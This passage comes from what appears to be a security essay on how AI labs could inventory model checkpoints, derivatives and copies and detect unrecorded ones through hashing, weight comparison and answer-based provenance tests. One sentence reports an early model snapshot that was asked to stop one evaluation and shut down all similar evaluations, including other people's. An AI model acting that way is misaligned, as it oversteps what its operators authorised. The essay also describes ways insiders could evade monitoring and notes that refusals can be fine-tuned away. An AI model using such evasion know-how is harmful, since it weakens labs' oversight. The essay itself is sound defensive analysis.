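Updates can also be very small, which is more worrying for security. One step changes few of the stored values, so *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) sends only the differences and rebuilds the new version exactly. After compression, the differences are up to about 100 times smaller than the full weights. For the invented lab's 2-terabyte model, an update could be about 20 gigabytes. An insider who had already taken one full version could keep it up to date with transfers too small to trigger an alarm set for terabytes.

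Listing all 4,320 versions separately would have little value, since most no longer exist by the time anyone reads the list. One entry for the whole run is enough if it gives the start and end dates, the number of steps and the machines that may receive weights. Any version saved to storage or loaded outside the run needs its own entry.

### Snapshots that labs test before a release

Labs usually call a checkpoint a "snapshot" when they test it. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The company then bases its judgment of the risk on both the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it.

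Anthropic also interviews snapshots about their circumstances, as part of its research into whether models have interests that matter morally. It interviewed four snapshots of Mythos 5 after training. For Opus 5, it asked the same 41 questions at regular intervals during post-training and also questioned the model from the end of pre-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same practice and says that outside testers may get versions trained against harmful behaviour, versions without that training, or both.

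Earlier models went through similar tests. thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check on whether that model was hiding its abilities. The check sampled 1,000 test transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only version.

One product name can thus cover at least four sets of weights that the lab has run and tested. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that urges labs to inventory the models they use internally, notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report groups such models by name and doesn't list each version. This grouping may be detailed enough for the public, but not for someone investigating a leak.

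Old models can also stay in use long after customers have stopped using them. The Fable 5.1 card mentions an internal environment in which Anthropic still runs all its previous Claude models, including some from before Claude 1.0. The inventory therefore needs to keep their entries open.

### Abandoned runs and side experiments

A lab trains many models that it never intends to sell. To test a design idea, Ling's developers train five small models, from 500 million to 8 billion parameters, and use the results to predict how the idea would work in a model 100 times larger. If the invented lab tested 20 ideas this way, it would have 100 extra models before it started the main run. These models are weak, and the smallest fall below the one-billion-parameter cut-off suggested earlier. Adding a line to the inventory for each of the others takes almost no effort.

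The inventory would have to include failed attempts at full size. Training sometimes becomes unstable, and engineers may then return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with other data or settings, but the checkpoints from the failed branch remain. A model that fell short of expectations might still be better than anything outsiders can download.

Restarts also make it harder to tell how many models were trained. The cluster that trained Solar Open ran 224 sessions on multiple machines in 73 days, but it certainly did not train 224 different models. The inventory should give each run one number that stays the same through every restart, and give each branch a new number.

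An executive could pass off a strong model as a failed experiment by cancelling the run on day 85, sending the team to other work and later having a few loyal engineers finish the model. The other staff would sincerely remember it as a failure. To guard against this, the lab could keep a cancelled run open in the inventory until someone outside the project has either found each checkpoint or confirmed its deletion.

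### Which unfinished models matter most

A late checkpoint can be worth nearly as much as the finished base model, while an early one is worth little because a thief would still have to pay for most of the training. Ling-1T's main pre-training used 20 trillion tokens, and the finishing stage that followed used 750 billion, or 3.6% of the total. If the invented lab spent $300 million on pre-training and a similar share remained when the checkpoint was stolen, the thief could finish it for about $11 million. This estimate is rough because the finishing stage uses longer texts, which cost more per token. The thief would also need suitable data and enough accelerators.

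The optimizer state makes it easier to resume training, but a thief could probably resume training without it. When Ling's developers resumed training a smaller Ling model without loading the optimizer state, its error rose for the first 1,000 steps, which they attributed to the missing state and a change of data. They were checking that different chips gave matching results, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that the missing state causes a temporary setback. A lab that deletes the optimizer state from old checkpoints saves space but gains little security.

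The order in which a lab uses its data also affects how far a checkpoint is behind the final model. Ling's developers raised the share of mathematics, code and other reasoning data from 32% in the first half of pre-training to 46% in the second, and left most of the worked examples of step-by-step reasoning until the end. A halfway checkpoint would probably be weaker at reasoning than its position suggests.

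Post-training then adds much of what makes a model useful. When Anthropic interviewed a version of Opus 5 that had only been pre-trained, its answers varied more and were sometimes incoherent. A thief who took that checkpoint would have to do some post-training to get good work out of it.

On the other hand, the stolen checkpoint would refuse few requests, because the lab saved it before training the model to refuse. Unfinished models can also behave worse in other ways. According to the blogger kenhuangus, the most severe incidents in Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview came from earlier snapshots. When asked to stop one evaluation, an early version shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's.

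If the lab teaches most of the skills before the refusals, the most dangerous checkpoint to lose is probably one from late in post-training, which has nearly all of the product's ability but few of its limits. Checkpoints from the last weeks of pre-training are the next most dangerous, because a competent group could finish the training for a small part of the original cost. Checkpoints from the first few weeks matter much less, though they could help a rival work out how the lab trains its models.

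### Whether to record every checkpoint

The main reason to record every checkpoint is that nobody then has to decide which ones are important. The training software can write an entry whenever it saves, and 2,160 lines of text take up almost no space. A rule based on capability would require testing the checkpoints first, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that some internal models may never be evaluated.

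But listing every checkpoint would not work either. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) notes that some training jobs need a checkpoint at every step. With a step every 10 seconds, the invented lab would record 777,600 states in 90 days, nearly all of which would stay in memory for less than a minute. Staff would soon stop reading the alerts from such a list, and a real discrepancy could go unnoticed among thousands of harmless ones.

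*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends an automated first check to decide which internal models need a full risk assessment. That check only works on models already on the list. A better threshold for adding a model state to the list is whether it outlasts the training step that produced it. The invented lab would record every checkpoint that reaches storage and every one that somebody loads outside its own run. It would include short-lived snapshots in the entry for the run.

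People make fewer unrecorded copies if they don't need to handle the files. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own authority, and suggests interfaces that let researchers do ordinary work without direct access. A researcher at the invented lab could ask such an interface to test checkpoint 1,512 or start a branch from it, and the interface would add any new artifact to the inventory. The engineers who maintain the interface could still bypass it, as could an executive with the authority to start a training run elsewhere.

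## Listing derivatives and recognising unrecorded ones

After training, the invented lab has a base model, No. 9, and a finished model, No. 17. Engineers then shrink No. 17 to run it more cheaply, adapt it for customers, and remove its refusals for safety tests. Each result is a derivative, an artifact made from another model's weights. Some derivatives are small enough to write on a scrap of paper.

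### Six ways to make one model from another

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) defines most of the methods used on Hugging Face. The table applies them to No. 17 and adds the helpful-only model. All sizes are illustrative.

| Derivative | How the lab makes it | Size | Works without No. 17? | What it keeps of No. 17's ability |
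|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | Rounds every weight to half a byte | 0.5 terabytes | Yes | Usually almost all |
| Full fine-tune | Trains further on new data, which can change every weight | 2 terabytes | Yes | Most, with gains on the new task and sometimes losses elsewhere |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of added numbers and leaves No. 17 as it is | 2 gigabytes | No | All of it, once someone adds the adapter to No. 17 |
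| Merge | Averages the weights of two or more fine-tunes | 2 terabytes | Yes | A blend of the parents' abilities |
| Pruned version | Removes half of the network, then usually retrains the rest | 1 terabyte | Yes | Less, depending on the cuts and the retraining |
| Helpful-only model | Leaves out the refusal training or reverses it | 2 terabytes | Yes | Nearly all, without the refusals |

Quantization needs no training. A program rounds each 2-byte weight, which can take about 65,000 values, to one of the 16 values that half a byte allows. Anyone with permission to read No. 17 can therefore make the 4-bit version, which takes under seven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. Weights can be compressed well below their usual size, so file size is a poor guide to what a file contains.

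Merging needs no training either. It is the same operation as averaging checkpoints, applied to models that have learned different things. If a weight is 0.20 in a fine-tune for programming and 0.30 in a fine-tune for legal work, an equal merge sets it to 0.25. The merged file is as large as either parent, and its inventory entry needs both parents' inventory numbers.

Pruning can change a model's shape a great deal. Meta made its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 partly by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It reduced the number of blocks (the repeated sections of the network) from 32 to 28, and the number of hidden units (processing units inside part of each block) from 14,336 to 8,192. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports these details and identifies which blocks Meta kept by comparing the two models' weights.

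Labs make helpful-only models because refusals interfere with testing. If a model declines every question about pathogens, testers learn how well it refuses but very little about its knowledge of them. The invented lab can start from No. 9 and repeat the post-training without the examples of refusal, or it can start from No. 17 and fine-tune it to comply. The parent field would contain 9 in the first case and 17 in the second. Both versions have the same architecture and file size as the product, so a storage engineer couldn't tell the three apart by looking at the files.

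A helpful-only model is probably the worst derivative for a lab to have stolen, because a thief could use it for harm without further work. Compared with stealing No. 17, though, it mainly saves the thief a step, since, as Nevo pointed out, someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Fine-tuning on a customer's harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally, so the lab should retest a fine-tune before copying "trained to refuse" from the parent's entry.

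### How small a derivative can be

The usual kind of adapter, known as LoRA, changes a model by adding a correction to some of its tables of weights. If W is one of these tables, the adapted table W′ is

W′ = W + AB

where A is a tall, narrow table and B is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million weights. In the smallest version, A is a single column and B a single row. They contain 20,000 numbers between them, and multiplying them produces a correction for all 100 million weights. Training sets only the 20,000 numbers.

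*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smallest ordinary adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million numbers. At 2 bytes each, they take up about 6 megabytes, the size of a few photographs. The invented lab's adapters are larger, at a billion numbers or 2 gigabytes, but still a thousandth the size of No. 17.

Morris and colleagues wanted to find out how much smaller an adapter could be. Their method replaces AB with a correction that is almost entirely fixed in advance:

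W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V are computed from W by a standard method for breaking a table into its main patterns. The P tables contain fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only the v values, which control how far the weights move in each fixed direction, and many layers can share the same v values.

The test used a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters and reinforcement learning on 7,500 school-level maths problems. The model made 90,000 attempts, four at each problem in each of three passes. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised its score on a separate set of problems from 76% to 91%.

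That gain may be overstated, because a second table in the paper, with figures from earlier work, gives the untrained model 88.2% on the same test. The average over six maths tests is a better guide. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers (26 bytes), and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, which changes all 7.6 billion weights. The 13 numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. With 196 numbers (392 bytes), the share was 87%.

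The result depended on reinforcement learning, and training on worked answers did much worse with so few numbers. Llama models responded less than Qwen models. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. They tested only maths, so the experiment does not establish that a few bytes could remove a model's refusals or teach it biology. But larger models needed fewer numbers, and the researchers expect that models with a trillion parameters could learn many tasks from a handful.

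An inventory can't fully cover derivatives of this size. An employee could memorise 13 numbers or write them in a notebook, and no search of the lab's storage would pick out 26 meaningless bytes. The numbers are useless without No. 17, but someone who has both can rebuild the derivative with the adapter software and the seed that generates the random tables.

Treating everyone who holds No. 17 as able to make its small derivatives is more realistic than trying to list changes of a few bytes. The invented lab would still list every adapter that its software saves, because this takes no extra work and helps staff reconstruct what customers used, but it would not rely on the list being complete. When judging how dangerous the theft of No. 17 would be, the lab would assume that the thief can fine-tune, and would fine-tune the model itself before testing it.

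If the lab tells a government that it has deleted a fine-tune with dangerous skills, a convincing promise would have to cover the parent model too. If the fine-tune was an adapter and its parent, No. 17, is still in use, anyone who kept the adapter can restore the fine-tuned model in minutes.

Adapters also make loaded copies harder to count. Morris and colleagues note that a server can keep many adapters in memory, more if they are smaller, and apply them to one shared model. One of the invented lab's 39 loaded copies might therefore serve a different model to each of 50 customers. The log of starts and stops should record the adapters on each machine as well as the parent model.

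### Missing parents on Hugging Face

Nobody outside a lab can see its internal derivatives, but Hugging Face offers a public comparison. Its users have uploaded millions of models, many derived from one another, and each upload has an optional field for naming its parent model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses this field to draw family trees from the records of 1.86 million models.

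IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Only 18 were direct children of the base model (5 fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions). The other 128 all descended from two of those fine-tunes. If IBM had listed the family but left out one of those two, every model below it would have lost its link to the base model.

A list of derivatives can't stop at a model's direct children, because people also use later generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from the site, reports that models that had been through two or more rounds of changes received 7% of downloads.

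*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a paper on a tool that traces models' ancestry, cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent. Developers trained some of those models from scratch, so the share with an unrecorded parent is lower, but the empty fields alone don't show how much lower.

The model card, a page of free text that describes a model, fills some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) ignored the formal field and searched the cards of 2,055 models with known parents, finding the right parent's name in 54.3% of cases. Many models have no card. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, close to the 64% implied by the earlier *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024). That paper judged that about 60% of models had no card or a card with no useful information about their origins. It estimated that fewer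 than half of the more informative cards named the direct parent, and the others often gave only the original ancestor. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) puts the share with no card at over 60%, but that figure probably includes the uninformative cards.

People also leave out how they made a model. Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 models and found that the method field was blank for more than half. They trained a program to infer the method from each model's tags and its configuration file, which describes the model's layers and settings. Filling the gaps raised the number of family lines they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning had been the most under-reported method.

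Measuring how often a stated parent is wrong is harder, because someone has to compare the models. A few cases have become public. In 2024, outsiders showed that a project called Llama3-V had substantially copied another team's model. In 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. Bin Adil and Aamir recount both disputes and note that each investigation depended on someone with the right skills having spare time.

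A lab should do better than this, since it can discipline staff who leave the field empty, while Hugging Face's users are mostly strangers with little reason to fill it in. Still, the numbers suggest that a lab shouldn't rely on people to type in the parent. The invented lab's fine-tuning and quantization software could write the entry itself, because it has to open the parent's file and so already has its number. The entry then wouldn't depend on staff remembering to make it. An insider could still create an unrecorded derivative by using other software or by saving a fine-tune of No. 17 under the name of a public model, and the lab would have to recognise it from the file or from the model's answers.

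### What a hash can identify

The quickest check is to compare hashes. The lab's software computes a hash for every large file in storage and looks for it in the inventory. If the storage engineer copied No. 17 and only changed the file names, the hashes would match and the lab would find the copy, even in a folder of old logs.

Any change to a file changes its hash, so the method can't recognise any of the derivatives in the table unless the lab has already recorded them. It also fails after changes that don't affect the model's behaviour, such as converting the files to another format or splitting them differently. The lab can solve part of this problem by hashing each table of weights separately, so that the hashes don't depend on how the tables are divided into files.

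Other harmless changes affect the tables themselves. Someone can reorder the hidden units in a layer, and as long as they rearrange the connections on both sides to match, the model will give the same answers as before, apart from tiny rounding differences. This works because adding the same numbers in a different order gives the same sum. A layer with only 10 hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a layer with 14,336 has far too many for a lab to list a hash for each one.

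A matching hash is excellent evidence that a file is a copy, but a mismatch is almost no evidence that the file doesn't contain the lab's model. Hashing is still worth doing first because it takes little compute and finds copies that nobody bothered to alter. For all other files, the lab needs to test how closely they resemble its model.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Training a model from scratch starts with new random weights, while fine-tuning starts with the parent model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Zhu and colleagues used this difference to build a test of whether two models began from separate sets of random weights.

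For two models with the same architecture, the test works as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models. Each row in its table of weights belongs to one hidden unit.
2. Measure how similar each row in one model is to each row in the other, and find the best one-to-one pairing.
3. Check whether the pairing follows the original order. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2. In unrelated models, the numbering of units is arbitrary, so the pairs come out in a random order.
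4. Calculate a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would show at least this much agreement by chance.
5. Repeat for every layer and combine the results into a single p-value.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the architecture of the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were known from public documents to be related. The test identified all 69, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after it split from Llama 2, and the test still detected the relationship. Under fairly mild assumptions about training, the p-values are exact, so a lab can choose its false-alarm rate.

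This version of the test relies on the order of the hidden units, so renumbering them defeats it. The paper's second version avoids this problem. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two separate sets of incoming weights. The test pairs up the two models' units once using the signals from one set, and again using the signals from the other. If the models are related, the two pairings agree whatever order the units are in; otherwise they agree only by chance.

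The second test also separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked when the researchers retrained one layer at a time from scratch. It can compare models of different shapes, which is how they traced the pruned Llama. Its results behave like p-values in practice, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they will. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, one of four checks gave a value of 0.027, a false match at the common 5% threshold. Related pairs gave much smaller values, so a lab could set a far stricter threshold and still detect almost all of them.

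Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling. If the invented lab finds a stray file related to No. 17, the file could come from No. 17, No. 9 or another fine-tune of No. 9. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) sets up a benchmark for this problem, with 411 pairs in which only the 22 documented direct parents count as correct answers. Knowing the family is usually enough for a lab to start an investigation, and access logs can help show which model the file came from.

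Checking every large file this way would be slow if the lab had to read each one in full. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool instead reads samples from fixed positions, at most 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It recognised a 4-bit quantized version of Mistral 7B, which scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape, on a scale where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction and 0 means no relation.

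The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. A merge is approximately a weighted average of its parents, so samples from the merge are the same weighted average of the parents' samples, and ordinary regression recovers the proportions. For one public merge with a known formula, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. The invented lab could use this to fill in a merge's parent field after the fact if it still had samples from the parents.

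In a trial with 15 models and 8 possible parents, the tool found all 13 true relationships and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. The trial was small, and the paper doesn't claim that the tool can detect relationships when someone has deliberately disguised a model. The paper also explains why a similarity score needs a comparison group. In the Pangu dispute, the accusers published a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. People argued about the number for days until someone showed that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7.

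All these tests need readable weights. If the storage engineer encrypts the stolen file, it will look like random data, and the lab will learn only that it has a large, unexplained file.

### Comparing two models' answers

Sometimes the lab can query a model but can't access its weights. For example, an engineer might run a private copy behind an internal web page, or a foreign company might sell access to a chatbot that behaves suspiciously like the lab's own. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) designed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*.

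The tester writes thousands of short random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". The tester sends each prompt to the suspect model, the possible parent and a group of control models that are certainly not the suspect's parents, then records only the first token of each reply and calculates how often the suspect's token matches each other model's. The possible parent counts as the parent only if its tokens match the suspect's significantly more often than every control's do, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

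Suppose the lab sends 3,000 prompts to a suspect model. No. 17 gives the same first token as the suspect on 1,350 of them (45%), and the closest control does so on 1,050 (35%). The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is nearly eight standard errors and very unlikely to be chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. With more prompts, it found more relationships but also reported more false ones, because it began to detect slight similarities between models that merely had similar training.

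The test's accuracy depends heavily on the controls. With only 4 controls picked at random, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on another, more varied set. A medical model will resemble other medical models, so a tester who compares it only with general chatbots may mistake the resemblance for parentage. Heavy fine-tuning can hide real parentage by wiping out the similarity that the test measures.

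The format of the prompts also affects the results. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, repeated the test on 770 pairs of models and measured the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, where 50% is guessing. The result was only 56% when many suspects received prompts in a chat format while the possible parents received plain text. It was 99% when every model received plain text. An outsider who tests a commercial chatbot usually can't choose the format, so their result may be closer to the lower figure.

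Zhang and colleagues' own method looks for shared unusual mistakes rather than shared correct answers, as a teacher would when checking for copying in an exam. They search 3,000 multiple-choice questions for about 40 that the parent consistently gets wrong, with high confidence, in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. Then they put those questions to the suspect model, with the options in several orders, and count how often it picks the same wrong answer. They set the threshold to falsely flag 1% of unrelated pairs, and the method found 87.8% of the related pairs.

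Even a 1% false-alarm rate can lead to many wrong accusations if real derivatives are rare. Suppose the invented lab tests 1,000 unexplained models and 10 of them come from No. 17. It can expect to find about 9 of the 10, along with about 10 false alarms, so more than half of its accusations would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a score as the only ground for an accusation. They tested models of at most 14 billion parameters and assumed that nobody was trying to evade the questions.

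A simpler use of the same idea is to check whether a service runs the model it claims to. *Forty Questions* (2026) used one-word answers to identify the models behind 96 public services, and 92 matched their labels. Two of the four mismatches changed between runs, so they were weak evidence of a false label. The invented lab could run a check like this on its own servers every night. But the check compares answers with stored profiles of known models, so the lab would learn much less about a derivative that nobody had profiled.

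Where the lab can read the model's file, comparing weights is clearly better than comparing answers, because it produces fewer errors and doesn't require choosing prompts or controls. The answer tests are for models the lab can reach only from outside. Both methods need a recorded model to compare with. If an executive secretly trains a model from a new random start, it has no parent in the inventory, so every test of parentage will correctly show that it is unrelated to anything there.

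### Which derivatives belong on the list

The lab could decide what to list by parentage, by capability or by missing safeguards. Each rule leaves out something a thief would want.

Under a parentage rule, the lab lists everything that contains weights from a listed model. The rule covers both weak and strong derivatives, and it is fairly easy to check because the lab can run the weight test on any file it finds. It should also cover models that reuse only some of a parent's layers. Zhu and colleagues found shared parts in StripedHyena-7B, which took some layers from Mistral 7B and the rest from elsewhere. But the rule misses a model trained on No. 17's answers through distillation, because that model contains none of No. 17's weights. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no examination of weights can detect distillation.

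A capability rule would include a distilled model if it was good enough. But as with other models, the lab would have to test each derivative before listing it, and some derivatives have no capability to test. A 2-gigabyte adapter does nothing until someone adds it to No. 17. A badly pruned model may fail every test today and recover most of its skill after a week of retraining.

If the lab lists only models that lack safeguards, it will have a short list of the most alarming artifacts, including the helpful-only model, the base model and any fine-tune that has lost its refusals. It will leave out No. 17 and the 4-bit version because both refuse harmful requests. That is a serious omission, because a thief with either one can remove the refusals. An executive could also easily get around the rule by adding a little refusal training to the helpful-only model and taking it off the list.

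Parentage is the best rule for deciding what to record, mainly because nobody has to assess the model first. The other two rules are more useful for deciding how closely to guard a model. The invented lab might keep the helpful-only model at one storage site instead of three, and let testers use it only through an interface. It could guard an adapter less closely when No. 17 isn't stored nearby. Distilled models would need a separate rule based on training records, since a lab can list the models whose answers it trained on even if no test of the weights would reveal them.

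A parentage rule still needs a threshold for which derivatives to record, and the 26-byte adapter shows that the threshold can't be based on size. The invented lab could use the same threshold as for checkpoints and record a derivative once somebody saves it to storage or loads it outside the run that made it. This would leave out thousands of temporary versions from experiments, as well as the numbers in an employee's notebook, which are useful only to someone who can obtain No. 17.

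## Finding copies in storage and in memory

Each artifact's entry has to list its copies, and for a model in wide use this is the hardest field to keep accurate. An engineer may save a finished model only once, but storage, backup and serving software then automatically copies it thousands of times.

Suppose demand has outgrown the 39 loaded copies of No. 17. The invented lab quantizes No. 17 to 8 bits (one byte) per weight and serves the resulting 1-terabyte version, No. 18, to most customers. All the figures for No. 18 are illustrative.

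### From one save to thousands of copies

The engineers save No. 18 to the training cluster's shared storage. If a cloud company runs that storage, the service automatically makes more copies in case a disk fails or a building burns down. According to Google Cloud's document on data deletion, last updated in May 2024, redundant copies can be local, regional or global, depending on the customer's settings. The service also moves data between facilities, within those settings, when hardware or network conditions change. If an engineer set up replication to five other regions last year, before No. 18 existed, the service will still store six copies of it.

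Google's backup systems take snapshots of its live systems every day, week and month. Some are full copies, and others are incremental and record only what has changed. A finished model never changes, so after the first backup, only the full snapshots would contain all of it. If each of the lab's six stores keeps six monthly full backups, that adds 36 copies after half a year. Staff who search live storage for No. 18 would miss these copies, because the snapshots combine the data of whole systems.

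Serving the model creates far more copies. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to download over a 10-gigabit connection, and customers won't wait that long, so the lab keeps the weights close to the accelerators. A data centre may have a download cache, which keeps files that one machine has requested so that nearby machines can fetch them quickly. Each serving machine may keep one copy of the files on its own disk and another in host memory, the machine's ordinary memory outside the accelerators.

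Software can make most of these copies before any customer asks for the model. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes several research systems that do this. One keeps model files in several layers of storage on every server. Another, DeepServe, predicts which models customers will want and loads them into host memory, while WarmServe loads them onto idle GPUs. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes FlashServe, which forecasts demand and keeps copies in host memory. FlashServe started models up to 49 times faster than a system that fetched them from remote storage.

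The table follows No. 18 from the first save to the accelerators.

| Where | What makes the copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster's shared storage | An engineer's save command | 1 |
| Storage in five other regions | A replication rule | 5 |
| Backups of the six stores | A schedule that keeps six monthly full backups | 36 |
| Download caches | The first machine in each of 20 buildings to request the files | 20 |
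| Local disks of serving machines | Start-up software | 12,500 |
| Host memory | Software that predicts demand | 3,000 |
| Accelerator memory | Software that matches capacity to demand | Up to 12,500 |

The total is up to 28,062 copies, and a person ordered only the first. Most of the research systems serve many smaller models from shared servers, so a lab with a few huge models may preload less. But huge models take longer to fetch, so the lab has more reason to keep them on local disks.

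People still make some copies by hand. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working towards RAND's highest security level, mentioned that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected labs to move them back into data centres. Until they do, a search of the data centres will miss those copies.

Automatic copying also gives an insider a quiet way to take a model. The storage engineer can add a sixth destination to the replication rule, and the storage system will then copy No. 18 and every later model there.

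The inventory should therefore list the rules that make copies as well as the copies themselves. For each replication rule, backup schedule and cache, it would give the destination, how long copies are kept, and who approved the latest change. The invented lab might have 50 such rules, which an auditor could read in an afternoon.

### How many copies fit in accelerator memory

The largest possible number of loaded copies depends on how many accelerators each copy needs:

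maximum loaded copies = total accelerators ÷ accelerators per copy

Eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each have 1,536 gigabytes in total. No. 18 takes up 1,000 gigabytes and leaves 536 for working data, mostly temporary data stored for each conversation. If the lab and its partners have 100,000 of these accelerators, they can hold 100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 copies.

That maximum changes with the precision of the weights. No. 17, at 2 bytes per weight, needs at least 11 accelerators, which in practice means two machines of eight. The same hardware could therefore hold 6,250 copies. The half-byte version fits easily on four accelerators, so the hardware could hold 25,000. An outsider who knows only how many chips a lab has could be wrong about the number of copies by a factor of four.

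Each accelerator in this example holds one-eighth of No. 18, about 125 gigabytes, and loses it when the power goes off, so someone who unplugged an accelerator and carried it away would get none of the weights. The disk in the same machine may hold all of No. 18, and it keeps its data without power.

### Why the number changes by the minute

Companies that serve models usually adjust the number of running copies to match demand, which is called autoscaling. *PhOSv1* (2026), a paper on starting models faster, describes the usual method. When requests for a model increase, a scheduling program picks idle GPUs, starts the serving software on them, and loads the weights from host memory or storage. When requests fall, it can give the GPUs to another model.

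*InstantInfer* (2026) lists reasons for reloading a model besides demand: a company may load a rarely used model only when someone asks for it, an update to the weights or settings requires loading the whole model again, and a crash requires restarting it. In the paper's tests, an already loaded model began to answer within a second. When the model had to start first, the start-up took more than 99% of the wait. That delay is the commercial reason for keeping spare copies ready.

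Suppose No. 18 has 7,000 loaded copies at 3 a.m. and 11,800 at 3 p.m. If staff check the machines one after another, they may count a copy in one building before it shuts down, then count its replacement in another. Automatic reports are faster but still lag. If 0.5% of the 12,500 machines are starting or stopping a model at any moment, about 60 won't match the central record. A private copy started by an engineer would be hard to pick out from those mismatches.

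The lab could ignore differences that disappear within a few minutes and investigate any that last an hour on the same machine. This would catch a careless engineer running a private copy, but a careful one could evade the check by stopping and restarting the copy every 50 minutes.

A list of the machines that may load No. 18, capped at 12,500, is much more stable. The lab adds and removes machines over weeks, and each one has a serial number and can be in only one place. The list won't show how many copies exist at a given moment, but few security decisions depend on that number. After a leak, investigators would mainly want to know which machines had ever held the model.

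### Copies on other organisations' machines

Many of the 12,500 machines would probably belong to cloud companies. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) contrasts training, which keeps changing weights on a few tightly managed clusters, with serving, which leaves finished weights on rented accelerators in many places for long periods. The lab controls the software on those rented machines, while the cloud company owns the hardware and the network.

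The weights may also be in a building that the customer owns. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a service that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced on 2 December 2026 to run Anthropic's Claude models inside customers' own data centres. The customer supplies the building, power and network connection, and AWS operates the machines. The Turkish bank Akbank is an early user. All the model's computing takes place inside the customer's perimeter, so the weights have to be there too.

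For a copy like this, Anthropic owns the weights, AWS runs the machine and the bank controls physical access to it. Each could reasonably assume that another is keeping track of the copy. The inventory entry should name all three, and the contract should state who reports when the machine moves, breaks or goes back to the factory.

Government sites are even harder to check. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI planned to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on the Venado supercomputer. It later installed o3, so an entry based on the announcement would have needed correcting. The weights arrived in May 2025, and in August the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network for weapons research, according to Keating, whom van der Weij quotes. The copy may have stayed in the same room, but people without clearance could no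 longer check it, so an entry should record the network as well as the address.

One address can also hold many copies. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that Venado has 2,560 chips that each combine a processor and an accelerator, and that researchers from three national laboratories share it. If each accelerator has 96 gigabytes of memory and the invented lab's No. 18 runs on groups of 16 accelerators, Venado could hold 160 copies of it. The invented lab might never learn how many were running. It could at least ask the government for a yearly written statement of which artifacts the government holds, on which machines, and whether it has backed them up.

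Outside evaluators usually test models by sending requests to the lab's servers, so they hold no copy. If an evaluator needs the weights, for example to study a model's internal workings, the lab can provide a machine on its own premises. A copy on the evaluator's hardware needs an inventory entry with an end date, because the files can easily stay there for years after a short project ends.

### The dispute over cloud staff

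If a lab's weights are on a cloud company's machines, some of that company's staff might be able to reach them. Anthropic and one of its critics, Oliver Habryka, disagreed publicly over whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out its safety commitments, covered those people. Habryka wrote *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude.

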